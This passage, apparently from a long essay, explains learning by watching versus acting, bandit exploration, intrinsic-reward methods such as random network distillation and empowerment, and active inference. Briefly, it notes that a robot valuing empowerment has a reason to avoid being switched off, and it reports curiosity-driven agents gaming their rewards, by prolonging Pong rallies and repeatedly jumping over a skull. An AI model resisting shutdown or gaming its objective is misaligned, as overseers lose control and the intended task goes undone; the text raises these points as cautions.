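Suppose that going left in some situation is worth 10 points and going right is worth 4. The active network has learned this, so it goes right only when it acts at random, say once in a hundred times. The passive network therefore gets plenty of data about going left and almost none about going right. Its estimate for going right depends mostly on how it generalises from other situations, and by bad luck it comes out at 11. When the passive network plays, it will go right every time. An active network with the same estimate would also go right, but it would get 4 points instead of the estimated 11, and the error of −7 would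 correct the estimate. The passive network's mistake can persist because the network generating the data doesn't overestimate going right, and so rarely does it.

Ostrovski and colleagues also tested whether inflated estimates explained the passive network's failure. These networks learn partly from their own estimates of what comes next, as in the temporal-difference method, so one inflated estimate can inflate others. The researchers replaced the passive network's targets with those of the active network. The passive network's estimates were then no longer inflated relative to the active network's, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. Inflated estimates therefore made the problem worse but were not its main cause.

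In a stricter test, the researchers trained one network, copied it, and froze the original. They then trained the copy on data from the original's continued play. The copy started with the same weights and skill as the network generating its data, but its performance still collapsed in all but the easiest games. Each update for a common action can also shift the estimates for rare ones, and the data contained too few examples of rare actions to correct those shifts.

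More training on the same data made the passive network worse. It did better relative to the active network when the active network behaved more randomly and so tried more of the alternatives. Giving the passive network some experience of its own helped most. When 10 to 20% of its data came from its own play, the gap between the two networks shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared.

These results don't show that watching must fail. Ostrovski and colleagues note that a learner with a separate entry for every action in every situation could avoid the problem if it had enough data. In 2020, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues had reported much better results from recorded Atari games. Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that this was because the earlier dataset was far larger, with 200 million steps, while their own held only the latest million. The passive network's data included every action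 the active network took, but the network had no chance to make its own mistakes. The carried kitten, by contrast, had no access to its partner's decisions to move.

### What watching cannot settle

More data can fill gaps in what a system has observed, but some questions stay open however much it watches. Suppose the lamp and the extractor fan in the robot's kitchen share faulty wiring. Let X be 1 when the lamp is on and Y be 1 when the fan is running. Each is 1 half the time, and they agree 80% of the time. The lamp's circuit may set off the fan (X causes Y), or the fan's circuit may set off the lamp (Y causes X).

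If the lamp's state (X) causes the fan's (Y), the lamp is on with probability 0.5 and the fan matches it with probability 0.8, so both are on 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time. If Y causes X, the same calculation, starting from the fan, gives the same answer.

| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Robot watches: both on | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Robot watches: both off | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Robot watches: only the lamp on | 0.10 | 0.10 |
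| Robot watches: only the fan on | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Robot turns the lamp on: fan runs | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Robot turns the fan on: lamp is lit | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Each observation is as probable under one hypothesis as under the other, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged. Each observation of the kitchen has 1.3 or 3.3 bits of surprise, but even a million observations give no information about which device controls the other.

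Now the robot turns the lamp on itself. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as do(X = 1), to distinguish setting a variable from seeing its value. If the fan normally controls the lamp, the robot has overridden that control, and the fan goes on running half the time as before. So

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = 0.8 \text{ under both hypotheses, but } P(Y=1 \mid do(X=1)) = 0.8 \text{ or } 0.5$$

If the robot starts with even odds and finds the fan running after turning on the lamp, the probability that X causes Y rises to 0.62. If the fan is off, the probability falls to 0.29. One attempt yields only about 0.07 bits of information on average, but if the fan runs in 16 of 20 attempts, the probability reaches 0.98.

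A hidden timer that controls both devices could produce the same observations. Turning on the lamp would then leave the probability that the fan is running at 0.5, just as it would if the fan controlled the lamp. To tell these two cases apart, the robot has to turn on the fan too. The lamp will then be lit with probability 0.8 if the fan controls it and 0.5 if the timer does.

Watching can sometimes reveal the direction of a cause. If the lamp always comes on a second before the fan, the fan isn't turning on the lamp, although a timer might be turning on both. But in the case above, the robot has only the frequencies, so someone has to intervene to find the direction.

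### The case against passive training

Many critics of language models argue that training on text leaves out this sort of contact with the world. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that whatever a model learns about the world comes second-hand, from people who had bodies and acted. An agent in active inference, by contrast, learns to model itself as the cause of changes in what it senses. They cite a study of three-month-old infants, who can't yet grasp objects well or understand other people's goal-directed actions. After picking up toys with Velcro mittens, the infants recognised the same actions in an experimenter wearing similar mittens. Di Paolo and colleagues don't rule out that future models, or models combined with robots, could become genuine cognitive agents.

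Pezzulo and colleagues (2024) make a similar criticism of "passive AI" in *Generating meaning*. Living things must predict and control what their actions will make them sense, so they constantly test their best models by intervening. Pezzulo and colleagues consider this testing essential to genuine understanding. It is hard to say what experiment would settle whether a system genuinely understands something, but their point about testing is easier to assess. In the lamp and fan example, a passive learner with the wrong causal direction would predict the observations perfectly, so no prediction error would reveal its mistake. It would discover the mistake only when it tried to start the fan by turning on the lamp.

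David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) that a system that learns from human data tends to be limited by what humans already know. A system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained physics through spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have explained it through Newton's mechanics. People got beyond those ideas by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton want AI agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

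This is an argument against relying on imitation alone, and language models now also go through reinforcement learning. AlphaProof also started from human work, so it is better evidence for combining imitation and reinforcement learning than for replacing one with the other.

Dupoux and colleagues propose such a combination. Their *System A* learns from observation, by predicting some parts of its input from others. It would explain why, between 6 and 12 months, babies become better at distinguishing the sounds of their native language and worse at distinguishing foreign ones. System A handles huge amounts of data well and can find abstract patterns in them, but it cannot choose what to observe next and has difficulty separating causes from correlations. *System B* learns from action, by adjusting what it does to reach a goal. Children learn to walk this way, by crawling and falling, without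 first trying to imitate adults. System B can find new solutions, but it needs a great many attempts and a well-specified reward.

Each system could offset some of the other's weaknesses. System A can compress the robot's camera images into a few useful features and predict what an action would do, which saves System B much trial and error. It can also identify where its predictions are poor, so that System B can collect better data there. Animal experiments give this some support. In *Passive exposure to task-relevant stimuli enhances categorization learning*, mice learned to categorise sounds better if they had also heard the sounds passively, before or during their active training.

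*System M*, for meta-control, controls which kind of learning happens when. It monitors signals such as prediction error and uncertainty, and connects or disconnects the other components in response. If the kitchen robot predicted a new coffee machine's behavior poorly, System M might first direct the robot's attention to a person using the machine, then let System B try the buttons, and later replay the attempts from memory. At present, engineers do this job. They train language models with a huge amount of System A learning (text prediction), followed by a separate stage of System B learning (reinforcement learning).

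Dupoux and colleagues call their design a blueprint and have not built the whole system. The design is still informative about objectives because System M may give the other two systems new targets and internal rewards while the agent is running. But System M's own rules would be fixed for the agent's lifetime. An outer process would select them over millions of simulated lifetimes, using a measure of fitness that people write. The agent could therefore direct its own learning and change many of its intermediate targets, but people would still choose the system's overall purpose.

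### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Pearl has argued that a system trained only on data cannot reason about interventions, whatever its objective function. A common reply is that the data may include interventions that other people carried out. Scientific papers report experiments, and programmers write down what they changed and what happened next. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the results of an experiment are still evidence about an intervention when someone only reads about them. They also asked whether a system could learn *how to experiment* by watching, and then find out things that nobody had shown it.

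The experiment used small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The links and their strengths changed in every episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn to a high or low value and observed the effects. It was then given a variable to maximise and took the best action. A network learned to imitate the expert's choices without acting during training, which is much like learning to predict the next token.

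In the training worlds, D never influenced E, even indirectly. The researchers then had the network act to maximise E in new worlds where D was the main influence on E. The network tried out the variables, discovered this new link, and used it to earn close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simpler rules, such as relying on correlations or repeating the earlier action that had produced the highest value.

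The network still had to intervene in each new world. When the researchers removed the experimental phase, or let the network only watch the variables, it did much worse. It also needed variety in training. It generalised well when trained on 1,277 different causal structures, less well with 428, and poorly with 195.

In a further experiment, the network had to decide which of ten variables to test, given a cue that marked the five that mattered. It correctly experimented on combinations it had never seen tested and left the irrelevant variables alone.

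Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had been trained only to predict text. In a simple game, one feature of an object, its colour, shape or texture, secretly determined the reward. The model was given four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered. It could find the right answer in a game where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had picked the best of ten sets of examples for each test, though they judged the sets on games about the two familiar features.

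Pearl's conclusion is therefore too broad if it covers any system that learns from recorded data. But the study doesn't show that passive training is as good as active training, and Lampinen and colleagues expect systems with active training to be more robust. The study's worlds were tiny, and the network was given the variables and the means of changing them. The expert supplied the general method of experimenting, so the study provides little evidence about whether a network could devise a new one. By watching, the network learned to find out how to reach goals, but the researchers chose the goal in every episode.

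### Who has to intervene?

The robot can learn by watching if it only needs to predict what it will see when people act as usual. Choosing between causes that predict the same observations requires an intervention, but someone else can make it. If a person turned on the lamp at random moments and recorded whether the fan was running, the robot could learn as much from those notes as from twenty attempts of its own.

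The notes must also make clear why the person acted. Suppose the fan really controls the lamp, and the person turned the lamp on only after hearing the fan. The notes would then show the fan running every time the person turned on the lamp, as if the lamp had started it. Pedro Ortega and colleagues described a related danger for systems that imitate experts. If an expert knows where the cups are and always goes straight to the right cupboard, a robot learning from recordings would find that whichever cupboard the expert opens has cups in it. In a new kitchen, the robot might pick a cupboard at random and take its own choice as evidence that the cups are inside. Lampinen's expert avoided this by experimenting in full view, so the network had access to everything behind the expert's decisions.

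If nobody has tested the wiring in a particular kitchen, there are no notes to learn from, so the robot or someone else must run the test there. Reading about other kitchens can teach the robot which switches to try, but not what the lamp in this kitchen does.

The robot has the strongest reason to act for itself when it needs to learn about its own behaviour. A person's notes are unlikely to cover mistakes that only this robot would make, such as gripping a cup too loosely because it misjudges the weight. Very broad data might include that mistake, but a few attempts of its own would reveal it much sooner. Ostrovski's passive networks improved for the same reason when some of their training data came from their own actions.

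The distinction between watching and intervening also applies to learning what people want. If a robot sees someone drink camomile tea every evening, the person may prefer it, or may have run out of everything else. Watching for more evenings won't show which explanation is right if the contents of the cupboard never change. Offering the person a choice of teas could, and so could watching a guest offer one. Either way, the robot would change only its estimate of what the person wants, while its aim would stay the same.

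## How is a machine made to explore?

Suppose the kitchen robot has to light a gas stove and has two lighters. It knows that the old one works half the time. It has never used the new one, which works 70% of the time. The robot earns 1 point for each flame. Researchers call this a *bandit problem*, after the slot machines nicknamed one-armed bandits, and call each option an *arm*. A *greedy* learner always picks the arm with the highest estimated reward.

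At first the robot treats every success rate for the new lighter, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule makes its estimate

$$\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

This is at least 0.5 whenever s is at least f. If the robot breaks ties in favour of the new lighter, it uses that lighter until failures outnumber successes, then goes back to the old one. It never tries the new lighter again, because using the old one gives it no information about the new one.

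Let h be the probability that failures ever overtake successes, starting from an even score. The first try fails with probability 0.3, and then they already have. With probability 0.7 it succeeds, and failures must first draw level and then overtake. Each of those steps has probability h, so

$$h = 0.3 + 0.7h^2$$

The solutions are 1 and 0.3/0.7. Successes come more often than failures, so some robots build a lead they never lose, which rules out 1. The answer is therefore 0.3/0.7, or about 43%. The lecture notes *Gambler's Ruin Problem* derive the same result for a gambler who starts with one dollar and wins each one-dollar bet with probability 0.7.

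Of the robots that give up on the new lighter, 70% do so after a single try. Nothing later corrects the mistake, because the old lighter works half the time, as the robot expects. This supports the second step of the argument about objectives, that a learner that keeps to what it knows is seldom wrong about it, so its mistakes about other things go uncorrected.

### When giving up is reasonable

Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied this kind of problem to a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. The seller optimally weighs the value of learning against immediate profit but might still never learn the true relationship, as Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010) explain in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*. Loginova and Taylor (2006), in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, attribute this to the cost of experimenting.

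This can happen with the lighters. If the robot is very impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5, a point one step later counts half as much. Using the old lighter forever is then worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ... = 1 point. After one failure, the new lighter's estimated success rate is 1/3. Even if the robot could learn the true rate after one more try, that try and everything after it would be worth only 0.875 points on average. An optimal robot this impatient therefore gives up on the new lighter after a single failure. A more patient one would keep trying for longer, but it too would stop after enough failures in a row.

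A seller can also stop learning without any bad luck. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, the share of customers who buy at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, half of them buy in both cases. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of 2/3 expects to earn the most on the next sale by charging 1. That seller will charge 1 forever and never find out which formula is right. Harrison and colleagues show that sellers who look only one sale ahead can drift towards such a price, and that sellers who avoid such prices learn the truth quickly.

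In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out in general when greedy learners get stuck. The cause is what they call a *decoy*, a possible world in which the worse arm would be the best choice and would give exactly the same reward as in the real one. For the robot, a world in which the new lighter works 40% of the time is a decoy, because using the old lighter can't rule it out. If the robot knew that the two rates added up to 1.2, the old lighter's rate would reveal the new one's, and a greedy robot wouldn't get stuck.

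Greedy learners fail in most of the standard problems that Slivkins and colleagues examined, although the probability of failure can be very small. They can succeed when circumstances vary enough that different arms look best at different times. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) adds that they can do well when there are very many arms, because a learner that drops the best arm may still find one nearly as good.

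### Random tries, optimism and sampling

The simplest remedy is to act at random now and then. With K arms, the *epsilon-greedy* rule chooses arm a with probability

$$p(a) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K & \text{if } a \text{ has the highest average so far} \\ \varepsilon/K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With ε at 0.1, a robot that has stopped favoring the new lighter still uses it in 5% of tries, so its estimate eventually recovers. But it also keeps using the worse lighter 5% of the time after it has learned which one is better. Researchers measure this loss as *regret*, the reward a learner misses compared with always choosing the best arm. In the long run, the greedy robots lose an average of 0.086 points per try, and the epsilon-greedy ones lose 0.01. In both cases, total regret grows in proportion to the number of tries, and *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems*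 (2014) notes that a constant ε cannot guarantee slower growth. In *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), Slivkins shows that if ε shrinks in proportion to t^(−1/3), where t is the number of tries so far, regret grows only about as fast as t^(2/3).

Random tries take no account of what the learner already knows. *Upper confidence bounds* do, by giving each arm the benefit of the doubt. The learner picks the arm with the highest value of

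$$\text{UCB}(a) = \bar\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n(a)}}$$

where μ̄(a) is the arm's average reward so far, n(a) is how often the learner has tried it, and T is the total number of tries planned. Suppose T is 1,000 and the new lighter fails on its first try. Its average is 0, but its bound is about 3.7, well above the old lighter's known 0.5, so the robot tries again. The probability that the new lighter's bound ever falls below its true rate is at most 2/T², or two in a million. Optimism has a price, however. If the new lighter really worked only 30% of the time, the robot would need about 345 tries to give up on it.

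*Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, uses the learner's whole belief about each arm. Before every choice, the learner draws a success rate at random from each belief and picks the arm with the highest draw. After one failure, the robot's belief about the new lighter is Beta(1,2), so it has a 25% chance of drawing a rate above 0.5 and therefore using that lighter again. More failures would lower that probability but never take it to zero.

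*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) compares these rules on three arms. The first has succeeded 600 times in 1,000 tries, the second 400 times in 1,000, and the third twice in five. A greedy learner keeps choosing the first. An epsilon-greedy learner divides its random tries equally among the arms, although the second is almost certainly not the best. Thompson sampling picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, given what the learner knows, so it picks the first 82% of the time, the third 18%, and the second almost never.

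### Paying the learner for something new

These rules suit a learner that can try the same few options many times. But suppose the robot has four actions to choose from at each step, and the only reward is in a pantry that opens after ten particular actions in a row. Random actions would succeed about once in a million attempts. Until the robot first opens the pantry, every reward is zero, so neither a greedy nor an optimistic rule can use rewards to tell which actions are better.

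Many methods therefore add an *intrinsic reward* that the agent's own software computes, so that the total reward at each step is

$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t$$

Here e is the reward from the task, i is the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much exploration counts. Reinforcement learning takes future rewards into account, so the robot can now learn to walk through three familiar rooms to reach an unfamiliar one.

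The simplest intrinsic reward is a *count bonus*, equal to 1/√n(s), or sometimes 1/n(s), where n(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s. With 1/√n(s), the robot gets 1 point for its first visit to a state, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. This works when there are few enough states to count. But a robot with a camera almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so nearly every count would be 1.

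In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues extended counting to images. They trained a model that assigns each image a probability based on the images so far. If that probability is ρ before the model trains on an image and ρ′ afterwards, the *pseudo-count* is

$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.0198, the pseudo-count is 1, as if the agent had seen the image once in its first hundred. A new image that resembles many earlier ones still gets a high count.

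*Prediction-error curiosity* needs no counts. The agent learns to predict its next observation and gets a reward for being wrong:

$$i_t = \lVert o_{t+1} - \hat o_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

where o is the observation and ô the prediction. As the agent learns how one part of its world behaves, the reward there fades and other parts become more attractive. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), agents with only this kind of reward learned to play many Atari video games without receiving any points from the games themselves.

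### The noisy television

A reward for prediction error never fades if the agent can't learn to predict what it sees. The white-noise television described earlier is the standard example, and Jürgen Schmidhuber identified the problem in 1991. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* tested this by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that switched to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

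Some agents in that test had a partial defence. They predicted only features of the scene that their own actions could affect, so they could ignore a distant screen. A remote control defeats this defence because it lets the agent change the picture, though unpredictably.

Agents can also get stuck like this without a television. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained an agent with prediction-error curiosity on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player searches a temple full of traps. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the researchers had the game repeat the previous action at random. An agent at the edge of a room therefore couldn't tell whether one more step would take it into the next room. It kept going back and forth between two rooms, collecting a reward for an error that learning could not remove.

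Burda and colleagues' alternative, *random network distillation*, changes what the agent has to predict. They take a neural network with random weights, f, and never train it. A second network, f̂, learns to reproduce the first one's output for each observation x, and the intrinsic reward is its remaining error:

$$i_t = \lVert \hat f(x_{t+1}) - f(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The output of f is meaningless, but it's always the same for the same image. The second network's error in predicting that output is therefore usually small for images like those it has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. Crossing into the next room may be unpredictable, but once both rooms are familiar, the agent doesn't earn much reward for seeing either.

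This doesn't remove every kind of noise, because each frame of white noise is a new image. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) also objects that the reward is hard to interpret. It is a distance between the outputs of two networks, and how fast it shrinks with repeated visits depends on training details.

### Information gain and learning progress

The agent in front of the television needs a reward for what it learns. One candidate is information gain. If θ stands for the unknown parameters of the agent's model and D for its data so far, the reward is

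$$i_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\,p(\theta \mid D, o_{t+1}) \,\big\|\, p(\theta \mid D)\,\big)$$

D_KL is the average log ratio of new to old probabilities, as in the earlier kettle example. Suppose a pixel on the television is lit at random half the time. After 100 frames, the next one still carries 1 bit of surprise, but its expected information gain about how often the pixel is lit is only about 0.007 bits. A robot that seeks information gain will therefore soon do better by looking elsewhere.

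To calculate the gain exactly, the agent would need a probability for every possible setting of its model, which is infeasible for a network with millions of weights, so researchers use approximations. One is to train several networks on the same data from different starting weights and reward the agent where their predictions disagree. The networks disagree about a room that the agent has never visited, but with enough data they all learn to predict the same average grey for white noise. This method takes more computation than training a single network.

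*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) instead estimates how much of the prediction error is noise and subtracts that amount from the reward. The estimate takes time to learn, and noise can still attract the agent until the estimate is accurate.

*Learning progress* is the rate at which prediction errors are falling. Suppose the robot's error in predicting a coffee machine falls from 8 to 4, 2 and 1 over four visits, while its error for the television stays at 10. A reward for raw error always favours the television, whereas a reward for learning progress gives 4, 2 and 1 for the coffee machine and nothing for the television. Schmidhuber also proposed this remedy in 1991, but for a long time researchers found it hard to use on a large scale.

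The main difficulty is that progress is a difference between two uncertain quantities. The agent's error in predicting the television might be 11 on one visit and 9 on the next, which looks like progress of 2. To find out that it is making no progress, the agent has to average over many observations and decide which ones belong together.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, use a second network for the averaging. The first network predicts the next observation. The second, g, learns how large the first network's error in each situation was before its latest update. The reward is

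$$i_t = g(o_t, a_t) - \varepsilon_t$$

where a is the action and ε is the logarithm of the first network's current error. With logarithms, halving an error earns the same reward whether the error was large or small. Hou and colleagues describe this reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, meaning that the two rise together. Their theorem is narrower than that. It assumes noise of a simple kind and proves that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and is zero exactly when the gain is zero.

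In experiments, rewarding learning progress helped agents explore when there was noise, but another method did better when there was none. Hou and colleagues measured how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent explored in a simulated car task. Without noise, agents rewarded for learning progress covered 77%, and those rewarded for disagreement among networks covered 91%. When agents could trigger random observations, coverage fell to 67% with learning progress and 61% with disagreement. With random network distillation, it fell from 46% to 28%. With only five runs per method, the six-point lead for learning progress under noise could be chance, but its smaller drop fits the theory. In a three-room maze, agents rewarded for learning progress explored the most under noise, but slightly less than those using another method when there was no noise.

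Neither learning progress nor information gain can distinguish noise from a pattern that is too hard for the learner. A robot that understands no Finnish might make no progress on a Finnish news broadcast and stop watching, even though it could have learned something if it had watched for a month.

### Rewarding control

*Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, has a different basis. It measures how much influence an agent's actions have over what it will later sense:

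$$E(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

I is the mutual information between the action A and the later state S′, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose among its actions in state s. If the robot can reliably reach any of four places from the middle of the kitchen, its empowerment there is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If it is locked in a pantry where its actions don't affect its later state, its empowerment is 0 bits.

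White noise gives the robot no empowerment because the robot has no influence over it. A remote control that reliably selects any of 100 channels would give it 6.6 bits, while a button that picks one at random would give at most 1 bit, for the choice of whether to press it. This reward avoids the problem of the noisy television, but it doesn't measure learning, so an agent can keep earning it in a place it already knows perfectly. To compute it, the agent needs a good model of what its actions do and has to search over all the ways of choosing them, which quickly takes a lot of computation. A robot that values keeping its options open also has a reason to avoid being switched off, which its designers might not want.

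### Montezuma's Revenge and what came after

For several years, Atari games with rare rewards were the main test of these methods. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, even a perfect player can go hundreds of steps between rewards. Early neural-network agents could not reliably leave the first room. In 2016, an agent using Bellemare's pseudo-counts got through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms.

Burda and colleagues compared random network distillation with prediction-error curiosity and with a standard learning method that had no curiosity reward. These are the average final scores in three games.

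| | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Venture* | *Pitfall!* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No curiosity reward | 2,497 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction-error curiosity | 400 | 1,712 | 0 |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | 1,859 | −3 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 6,464 |

The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. Another received no points from the game and found 21 in one run through curiosity alone. But Burda and colleagues concluded that their method did not enable agents to plan exploration over long periods. The first level has six doors but only four keys, each of which opens one door. To finish, the player must leave two easy doors shut and save the keys for the last two doors. The agents did this only rarely and by luck, because opening an easy door brought an immediate reward.

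*Go-Explore*, which Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2019, dealt with another weakness of intrinsic rewards. An agent may use up the novelty rewards on its way to a promising place, wander off, and never find its way back. Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has reached. It picks one, returns there without exploring on the way, and then tries new actions. This raised the average score in *Montezuma's Revenge* to over 43,000, and to over 650,000 when the researchers supplied knowledge about the game. The first version returned by reloading saved games, which a physical robot can't do, but a later version learned to return by itself. In 2020 *Agent57*, from DeepMind, beat a standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari set. It combined several kinds of novelty reward and used upper confidence bounds to decide how much to explore.

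Atari scores then stopped being a useful measure of progress, so researchers moved to larger worlds such as Minecraft and to unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported that their *DreamerV3* system had learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. It learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of actions, and practises inside that model. Its only incentive to explore was a small reward for keeping its actions varied. But the researchers also gave it a point for each of twelve milestones, from collecting wood to finding a diamond, which solved part of the exploration problem for it. Exploration has since become a concern in training language models too, because reinforcement learning can narrow the range of answers they try.

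A world model also lets an agent plan what to learn, whereas the intrinsic rewards described so far are mostly given for novelty the agent has already found. In *Sophisticated Learning* (2023, revised 2025), Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues had agents imagine possible futures and work out how each observation along the way would change their beliefs and improve their later choices. The agents chose actions by expected free energy, a measure from active inference that combines getting preferred results with reducing uncertainty. They foraged on a simulated 10-by-10 grid where the location of food and water changed with the seasons. In early trials, they survived 8% longer than similar agents that didn't imagine their own learning, and 35% longer than agents based on a Bayesian form of reinforcement learning. After enough trials, the similar agents did equally well, so the gain was in how fast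 the agents learned. The grid is also far simpler than a kitchen, where an agent would have far more possible futures to imagine.

Novelty alone can be a poor guide for robots, which can find endless new ways to wave an arm in the air. In 2025 Cansu Sancaktar, Georg Martius and colleagues presented *SENSEI*, which adds a measure of what people might find interesting. They had a model trained on images and text choose the more interesting picture in each of many pairs. They turned these choices into a reward and combined it with disagreement among networks in the robot's world model. In simulation, the robot interacted more with objects on a desk under the combined reward than when rewarded for disagreement alone.

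### Who decides what is interesting?

In SENSEI, people clearly chose what would count as interesting for the robot, and the same is true of every signal in this section. Designers choose the formula for the intrinsic reward, the features that distinguish one situation from another, and the weight β given to exploration relative to the task. Training then maximises the resulting reward as it would any other.

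Rewarding curiosity can produce unwanted behaviour. When *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* used curious agents for both players in Pong, the agents learned to keep rallies going instead of trying to win. Once Burda and colleagues' agents had collected all the points they knew how to get, they often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull. The researchers suspected that such dangerous moments kept earning a reward because they stayed rare in the agents' experience. In both cases, the agents were doing well by the objective their designers had given them.

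In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of curious agent. One investigates a subject that someone else has set. The other, which they call *open-ended*, also decides what to investigate and may invent its own tests of success. Their example is Schmidhuber's *PowerPlay*, a framework in which the agent generates its own questions. Such an agent would revise its subgoals far more freely than a robot looking for a cup. But although PowerPlay's agent can replace any of its questions, its designers chose how to measure their worth. They reward the agent for *compression progress*, a form of learning progress in which it finds shorter descriptions of its experience.

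## What makes people and animals look for information?

Unlike the machines described so far, animals have interests that no designer chose, and they sometimes give up food for information they can't use. Thomas Zentall and Jessica Stagner had pigeons choose between two options and then wait for their food. One option always gave three pellets. The other gave ten pellets a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of two, but a signal during the wait showed whether food was coming. The pigeons preferred the option with the signal, although the signal didn't bring the food any sooner and they couldn't act on the information.

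Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues, in *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* (2019), list similar results for starlings, rats, monkeys and people. They also mention a rival explanation, that animals enjoy looking forward to food once they know it is coming. The pigeons may have been giving up food for the anticipation rather than the information. In either case, an animal that only maximised pellets would have taken the three pellets.

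### One formula for food and information

Active inference has a single formula for the value of food and the value of information. An agent compares possible plans by their *expected free energy*, G, and favours the plans with the lowest. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, split it into two parts, which come to roughly

$$G(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln Q(s \mid o, \pi) - \ln Q(s \mid \pi)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ln P(o)\big]$$

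Here π is a plan, s is the hidden state of the world (such as where the food is), o is what the agent would observe, and Q is the agent's beliefs. The first average is the expected information gain. The second measures how well the likely observations match the agent's preferences. Both have a minus sign, so a plan has a low G when it is expected to bring information, preferred outcomes or both. With natural logarithms, the unit of information is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

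P(o) is unusual because it describes what the agent wants, although it looks like a forecast. *Learning action-oriented models through active inference* (Tschantz, Seth and Buckley, 2020) gives the example of an animal whose model makes a blood temperature of 37°C very probable. The animal acts to keep its temperature there because any other reading would be "surprising".

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) derive the formula in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, showing where the agent's preferences enter it. They start with the expected surprise of future outcomes and split it into an information part and a part containing the probability of each outcome if the agent took a given action. The formula contains no goals until they replace that probability with a distribution that describes what the agent prefers.

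The information term needs an assumption too. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) point out in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* that an agent interpreting past observations tries to fit the data while changing its beliefs as little as possible, but tries to change them as much as possible when choosing what to do next. In 2021 Beren Millidge, Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley showed that what they considered the most natural way to extend free energy into the future discourages exploration. Curiosity therefore doesn't follow from minimising surprise alone, and theorists get it by choosing an objective that includes it.

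### A mouse in a T-shaped maze

Sajid and colleagues simulated a mouse at the centre of a T-shaped maze. Cheese is equally likely to be in the left or right arm, and a cue in the lower arm shows which. The mouse has two moves and cannot leave the left or right arm once it enters. Its preferences are 6 for finding the cheese, −6 for not finding it and 0 for anything else. These numbers are logarithms, so the mouse acts as if finding cheese were about 400 times as probable as sitting at the centre. The cheese turns up in the correct arm 98% of the time.

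The cue shows which of two equally likely places holds the cheese, so the information gain is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Entering an arm also gives information about the cheese's location, but slightly less reliably, so the gain is 0.60 nats. The scores below for the first move leave out a constant that is the same for every move.

| First move | Information gain | Average preference | G |
|---|---|---|---|
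| Stay at the centre | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the left or right arm | 0.60 | 0 | −0.60 |
| Visit the cue | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |

After visiting the cue, the mouse knows where to go, and the correct arm has an average preference of 0.98 × 6 − 0.02 × 6 = 5.76. In the simulation, the mouse went to the cue and then to the cheese in all 50 trials. Another mouse, which had no preferences, read the cue but never fetched the cheese. A third, with preferences but no information term, was indifferent between visiting the cue and staying where it was.

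Sajid and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise expected utility fail to use informative cues. But their reward-seeking mouse was also handicapped by scoring whole sequences of moves that stayed the same whatever it saw on the way, such as "cue, then left". The cheese is on the right half the time, so this sequence averages 0, the same as ignoring the cue.

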